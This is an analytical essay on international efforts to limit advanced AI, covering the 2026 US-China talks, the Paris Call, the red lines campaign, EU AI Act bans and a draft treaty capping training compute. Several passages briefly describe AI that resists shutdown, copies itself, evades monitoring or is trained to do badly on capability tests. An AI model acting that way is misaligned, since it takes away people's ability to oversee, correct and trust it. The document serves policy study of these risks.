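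The planned U.S.-China AI incident channel is a small positive goal, since each side has to staff it and report problems with its own models. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to give rapid warning of serious incidents. He expected the dialogue to cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

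Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks.

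Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

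Those descriptions could produce very different rules. A drone makes a military decision when it picks its own target, so a ban covering every such decision would outlaw many autonomous weapons. A ban on launching a major operation without a human would still allow them, and it would be easy to keep, because no government is known to want a machine to start a war. The narrower reading seems more likely, since American diplomats in Geneva were arguing that same week for voluntary norms on autonomous weapons.

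The Shenzhen agreement is also less well documented than the Lima agreement. The public description comes from Bessent. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement did not ease the rivalry over AI either. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

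### Promises to test and report

On 21 September, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. Other countries can still sign.

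The signatories declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. It would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", for example if a company built a model with a dangerous new ability, but the signatories do not propose that anyone would have to stop.

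The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed, and both governments and companies signed it. About 50 people joined the talks, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

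The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish findings that are not sensitive. Governments commit to offering safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and building mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

The red lines campaign proposes a ban on AI that humans cannot shut down. If tests showed that a developer's shutdown mechanism might fail, the ban would require the developer to stop. The Paris shutdown promise, which companies signed, would let the developer continue and only require more work on the mechanism.

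Far more countries signed a separate French-led declaration on protecting children from AI. *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (The National, 2026) reports that dozens signed it at the same Paris forum. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a promise to protect children is popular almost everywhere and threatens few governments' plans.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The announcement, Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sounds like a prohibition, and its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Yet its four guardrails are all goals:

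- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point, but none of the four guardrails forbids building it. The compact is still a proposal. The G20 works by consensus and, unlike the signatories of the Paris Call, includes both the United States and China, so either country could block or weaken the compact.

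### The campaign for red lines

The campaign for AI red lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, calling for an international agreement "by the end of 2026". More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed, according to *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, Ahmet Üzümcü, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The politicians signed as individuals, and no government has signed.

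The signatories agreed that there should be red lines but did not agree on what they should be. The campaign offers examples, such as bans on AI that copies itself without permission or poses as a human, but does not endorse any of them. This is the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, because the signatories share a principle but have not yet agreed on a specific result.

The call was easier to sign because it left the lines undefined, but governments would have to define them. The campaign cites the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning as a precedent, but that declaration's history is discouraging. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a binding ban on cloning babies, which hardly any government opposed. The talks failed because the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration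 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

The campaign has since held six workshops in five countries, with diplomats, researchers and AI companies. The same six dangers came up each time: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is some evidence of common ground, but people who attend a workshop on red lines presumably already favour them.

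The organisers said that success by the end of 2026 might mean, for example, that the General Assembly welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or that a group of ministers started negotiating a treaty by themselves. By 5 December there was no sign of either. The governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call took up many of the campaign's concerns, but as requests for testing and reporting. Meanwhile, some campaigners had turned to narrower limits, including draft treaties against superintelligence.

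Some of the proposed red lines would have required testing anyway. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* separates bans on how people use AI from bans on how AI systems behave. A government can enforce a ban on social scoring by punishing whoever does it. But a ban on AI helping anyone make a biological weapon would require developers to show before release that their systems will refuse, even when someone tries to trick them. According to the article, developers probably cannot show this for many current systems. Such a ban would therefore either require much new safety work or keep those systems off the market.

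### Binding bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest AI bans. Since February 2025 it has prohibited social scoring, harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and several uses of biometric data. Police may not scan faces in public in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

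On 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced, the EU also began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and came from an amendment that took effect in July. According to *The National Law Review*, the same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that make these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

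The same governments added a ban and delayed a set of positive duties in a single amendment. This contrast is among the best evidence from AI for the common view, because the law and the institutions are the same in both cases. But cost is still a likely explanation. Hardly any reputable European company depends on nudification apps, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of businesses, and the technical standards needed for those duties were late.

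The EU is also a poor model for a worldwide agreement because it has a parliament, courts and regulators, and its governments can outvote one another. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses. Its bans mostly cover what people do with AI, and none limits how capable a model may become. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, much as the Paris Call asks.

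### Who signs what

| Agreement | Date | States | US | China | Main content | Binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO recommendation | Nov 2021 | 193 | No | Yes | Goals, two bans | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28, plus EU | Yes | Yes | Goals | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Sept 2024 | Open to others | Signed | No | Goals | If ratified |
| Lima statement on nuclear use | Nov 2024 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Ban | No |
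| Paris summit statement | Feb 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Goals | No |
| Call for Control | Sept 2026 | 20 | No | No | Goals | No |
| Incident channel | Sept 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Goal | No |
| Paris Call | Nov 2026 | 9 | No | No | Goals | No |
| Shenzhen, military decisions | Nov 2026 | 2 | Yes | Yes, by the US account | Ban | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed Nov 2026 | None yet | – | – | Goals | Undecided |
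| EU AI Act's bans | From Feb 2025 | 27 | No | No | Bans | Yes |

Most of the texts with many signatories call for testing, reporting and cooperation, and they contain few bans, which are usually narrow. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the campaign's "lowest common denominator" argument, at least for breadth of agreement.

The United States and China have agreed on broad statements as well as narrow limits, since both accepted the Bletchley Declaration and the UN resolutions of 2024. But among the agreements above, the only ones they have both accepted since 2025 are two-country deals, one of which is a channel for talks. The American election probably explains this change more than the form of the rules does. The Trump administration distrusts broad international regulation of AI, and within a month of taking office it refused to sign the Paris statement.

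One objection is that vague duties attract signatures because they require little. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The wording supports this criticism. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by doing what it already does. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which means little in a country with no such standards.

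This objection fits Bletchley better than it fits the events of autumn 2026. If the Paris Call required nothing of its signatories, one might expect more than nine governments to have signed it, although the list was still open and had grown by half in a day. The two American–Chinese bans require no more of the two governments than the Paris Call does of its signatories. Neither government has had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and Bessent presented the Shenzhen agreement as unrelated to competition over AI.

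Promises that require little of governments can still be a useful first step, as the 1985 ozone convention was. Shared tests and incident reports could likewise help governments decide where to set a limit on AI. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and neither government has promised to take part in the testing and reporting that the Call for Control and the Paris Call describe.

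## What a limit on advanced AI development would need

The 2026 agreements on testing and reporting would not make any company stop building more capable AI. The most detailed plan for making companies stop is the 15-article treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The plan needs the United States and China to lead it together, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to do so.

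### The draft treaty

Article I of the draft forbids members from building superintelligence or letting anyone on their territory build it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a model fits that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above certain limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

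Training is the process in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The limits count the arithmetic operations this takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site |
| Above 10^24 | Ban, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |

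The upper limit of 10^24 operations was strict even for 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, had used about three times as many, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Members could keep running those models but could not train them much further.

To enforce these limits, members would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, each would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and put them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a hobbyist could not easily break the ban by accident. Inspectors at the declared sites could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work that operators reported. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

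The draft also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, since either would let developers build more capable AI with fewer resources. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The treaty would be run by a council with only the United States and China as its first members, and each could veto its decisions. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the council's consent, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The biological weapons ban has the same weakness, because permanent members of the Security Council can veto investigations. The draft treaty partly compensates for this weakness by relying on the two countries' spies.

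Members could not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this last resort as a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". The right would also apply to members that broke or left the treaty.

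For a country with no AI industry, most of the draft is an ordinary ban. The American and Chinese governments, however, would have to shut down much of what their most valuable companies do and then keep monitoring them. The drug conventions likewise forbid a trade and require governments to police it.

### Narrower bans

Governments could ban particular AI abilities instead of limiting training. Finke's examples include the ability to copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed several principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

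Bans like these target the danger more directly and leave other AI alone, which should make them easier for countries to accept. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what AI can do, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. By the time a test finds a forbidden ability, the model already exists, and someone could steal it or use it secretly. A limit on training operations is cruder, but inspectors can apply it before training starts.

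Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence itself. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, and that one careful company could not stop a careless one from building it. It therefore calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on a treaty. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

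Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks a ban on superintelligent AI could attract every government. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This is a stronger version of the usual argument for prohibitions, because it implies that even the most powerful states would gain from abstaining. But it can persuade only governments that believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that thinks its own scientists could control it has a strong reason to build it first.

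### What members would give up

Governments and companies want advanced AI far more than armies wanted blinding lasers. In this respect AI is closer to the bomber, which most great powers refused to give up once it looked useful.

Browne's argument implies that superintelligence is different, since a weapon that nobody controls is useless. But biological weapons had a milder form of this drawback, and the Soviet Union still built an enormous arsenal of them. The draft treaty would also stop AI development well before superintelligence, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Members would give up the next several generations of models, some of which might be safe and very profitable.

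Narrower AI is the obvious substitute. The draft allows and even encourages AI for diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modelling the climate and driving cars. This would preserve some of the benefits, but it would be a less complete substitute than the replacements for CFCs were. A refrigerator with a new coolant does the same job as the old one, whereas companies pay for general models largely because one model can do many different jobs.

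The nuclear test ban is a better comparison, because it lets countries keep the weapons they have already tested. Members of the AI treaty could likewise keep using existing models. This would benefit whichever member had the best models when the treaty took effect, much as the test ban benefits the United States. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, presumably because other countries would have time to catch up.

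### Finding hidden training

Large data centres are about as easy to find as missile silos. Miotti notes that they use as much power as small cities and appear in satellite images. Governments could also intervene at a few points in the chip industry, as they could in the CFC industry. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC needs. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

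Smaller data centres are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how easily governments could locate chip clusters of different sizes. The training times below follow from their estimate that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 operations.

| Hidden H100s | Time to pass 10^24 | Time to pass 10^26 | Chance of finding them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | May be poor |
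| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Good |

A country could therefore break the draft's limit in four months with a group of chips that inspectors might well miss. To exceed a limit of 10^26 in the same time, it would need 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably find. A low limit keeps AI further from danger but is harder to enforce. With 2025 methods, a secret model just above 10^24 would be no better than models anyone could already download, but such a violation would become more worrying if methods improved.

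The ban on research would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough to track. But they admit that a small team working on a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. As with biological weapons, a few people with common equipment could then do the forbidden work.

Inspections would also expose secrets. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, a member would have to give the treaty's technical staff its training code and supervised access to its data. Lighter inspection of military data centres would make the treaty easier to sign, but those are also where a government would be most likely to cheat. The conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe could therefore prevent a deal.

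### Countries outside the treaty

A common objection to a limit is that whoever refused it would take the lead. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they estimate that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

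They hope to prevent this by denying chips to countries outside the agreement, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. AI chips suit this approach even better than CFCs did, since far fewer companies can make them. Countries could still smuggle chips or keep using those they already had. But most countries depend on American or Chinese technology and would find it expensive to stay out.

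Trade limits would do much less to keep China or the United States in a treaty, because each could make or obtain enough chips to continue alone, at least for a while. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres over a violation. Threats of force are credible mainly against weaker countries, as when British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian waters. China and the United States would therefore have to comply mostly because each wanted the other to comply.

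### A limit that moves

A compute cap, meaning an upper limit on training operations, would restrict AI development less over time, even though it looks as clear as New START's limit of 1,550 warheads. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this efficiency was rising about sixfold a year.

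Suppose governments set the cap at 10^26 operations, the figure that a 2025 California law uses to define the most advanced models. A year later, a developer could train a model within the cap that would originally have taken 6 × 10^26 operations. After two years, it could train one that would originally have taken 3.6 × 10^27. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

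Navies faced a slower version of this problem between the world wars, when they built better ships within the same tonnage limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a given level of ability nearly eightfold each year.

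The draft treaty assumes that efficiency rises only threefold a year, based on an earlier estimate. At that rate, in a little over four years, training within its limit of 10^24 operations could achieve what now takes 10^26. At the sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half years. The ban on research is meant to slow these gains, and it might, since the estimates come from years in which anyone could publish or test new ideas. The draft also lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

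A treaty with a cap of 10^26 operations might have left much of the leading AI work in 2026 untouched, even if it had caught the largest models. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer operations than that, in many cases far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the models below the cap included some of the most capable available. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Someone replied that the statement covered only "most" models, so the largest could have used more.

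### Measuring the models instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would promise not to train models below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor them.

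Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea but thinks loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

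A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model. And a limit on pretraining might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Besides loss, he would track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Researchers already have ways to put models' overall ability on a single scale. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to give each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get 50 percent on it, and a more able model should come closer to 100 percent. They ranked o3 well above GPT-4.5, at 2.51 against 2.09. A treaty could set a maximum score on such a scale, though a developer might then train its models to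 do badly on the tests.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI was doing, how well people oversaw AI agents, and how the company divided its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and much of the remaining computing power serves customers. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat on a simple record-keeping system, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

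This limit doesn't require predicting what a model can do, but it allows more computing power for this research as a company's total grows. If a company tripled its total computing power, 20 percent of the new total would equal 60 percent of the old one, so it could do almost as much of this research as before.

Kaplan's measures reflect the danger better than a count of operations does, though they would be harder to use between rival governments. China could estimate the size of an American data centre from orbit, but to find out how well an unreleased American model evaded monitoring, its experts would have to test the model or trust someone who had.

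### How a limit would end

Most proposals for limiting AI would lift the limit once AI became safe enough, but Finke found no similar condition in the treaties he surveyed. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting a limit, including years of success in research on controlling AI and an international AI project that proceeds cautiously. Finke doubts that governments could agree on conditions like these in advance.

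Finke proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely allowing more powerful training. These conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. Finke borrows from the 1985 ozone convention, under which governments did research before agreeing on cuts, but his version would begin with the limit and settle the conditions for relaxing it later.

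Under Finke's plan, a member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that buys enough chips to match the treaty's leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, so a member that noticed the construction at the start could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build advanced AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

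By contrast, Scher and colleagues propose that a member give 12 months' notice before leaving and hand over or destroy its larger groups of AI chips. That would give the remaining members much more protection. But a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to give up its chips first, and great powers might refuse to join under those terms.

Finke's fixed term has a different problem. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, an unchanged cap would after five years let companies train systems that would once have needed 7,776 times as many operations. With a threefold yearly gain, it would be 243 times as many. Finke accepts that a compute cap would not stop AI from improving, but with gains this large, members would have to lower the cap several times during the five years. Companies would also prepare to start large training runs on the day it expired. If governments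 were still arguing then, the limit might lapse, as New START did.

### Is it too early for a ban?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate about existential risk was "very premature". He thought it should wait until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He later compared the debate to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners. On this view, engineers can't make a technology safe before they know how it will work, and early rules would mostly protect large companies from competition.

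LeCun's comparison is a good argument against detailed safety standards, but governments need to know less about a technology to ban it than to write such standards. They banned blinding lasers before any army had used one in war. The short-lived 1899 ban on dropping bombs from balloons better supports his point, because governments adopted it before they knew what aircraft could do.

AI has also changed a lot since 2023. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that an Anthropic model called Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. This does not prove that such models will lead to superintelligence, and LeCun doubts that they will. But if a company built a dangerous model while governments waited for proof, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train new ones. Scher and colleagues expect that to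 require much more intrusive inspections.

The loss of benefits is a harder objection to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI and might last for decades, during which some people would die of diseases that better AI could have helped to cure. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear power station. People who think the chance is one in 10,000 can reasonably disagree. So can those who think the risk is high but doubt that a pause would reduce it, since governments might use a pause to build secret data centres.

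### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Miotti compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons because building either takes a large industrial process that outsiders can trace. He adds that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation would work, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation explains much of that record, and non-proliferation is meant to stop more countries from acquiring the weapons, not to prevent their use. Four countries have acquired them since shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

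Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence, built by anyone, about as dangerous as a full nuclear war. If they are right, an AI treaty with the NPT's record of four failures would be a disaster. Their draft treaty therefore demands much more than the NPT does, including action against countries that never joined.

Browne expects superintelligence, unlike a nuclear bomb, to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. This makes a ban more urgent but also weakens deterrence, because threatening a government would not help if it had already lost control of its AI.

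In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites earlier weapons bans and the Montreal Protocol to show that governments have done similar things before "to some extent", but he does not think these precedents make his treaty a normal one.

### Adding shared benefits

Scher explains that the NPT let a few countries keep nuclear weapons and compensated the others by letting them use nuclear power. His draft treaty offers a similar bargain, since only members could own large groups of AI chips. It has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's fund, and the council's members would pay for the organisation that runs the treaty.

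Governments could combine the limit with a duty to share the AI that remained legal. For example, members could get cheap access to existing models for their schools and hospitals, along with any drugs that specialised AI helped discover. This would give countries with no AI industry a reason to join and to report smugglers.

Sharing benefits would do less for the United States and China, the countries that matter most to a limit on AI. The Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer members, but an AI limit would cost American and Chinese companies the most, and sharing benefits would make the treaty even more expensive for both countries. The main thing they could gain is each other's restraint, and perhaps protection from a technology that neither could control.

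The promise to share benefits would also be a positive goal, and similar promises have often been disputed or unfulfilled. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still argue over cooperation on peaceful uses of biology, and the drug conventions have not brought enough morphine to poor countries. If the benefits were slow to arrive, members might see the limit as a way for two countries to protect their lead, much as many governments see the NPT.

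Members could also misuse shared equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips could be just as easy to misuse, so it would be safer to keep them in monitored data centres and give other members access over the internet. The treaty's managers could also withdraw that access immediately if a member cheated. But a country that relied on American or Chinese data centres to run its hospitals would have reason to fear that the host government might cut it off over an unrelated dispute.
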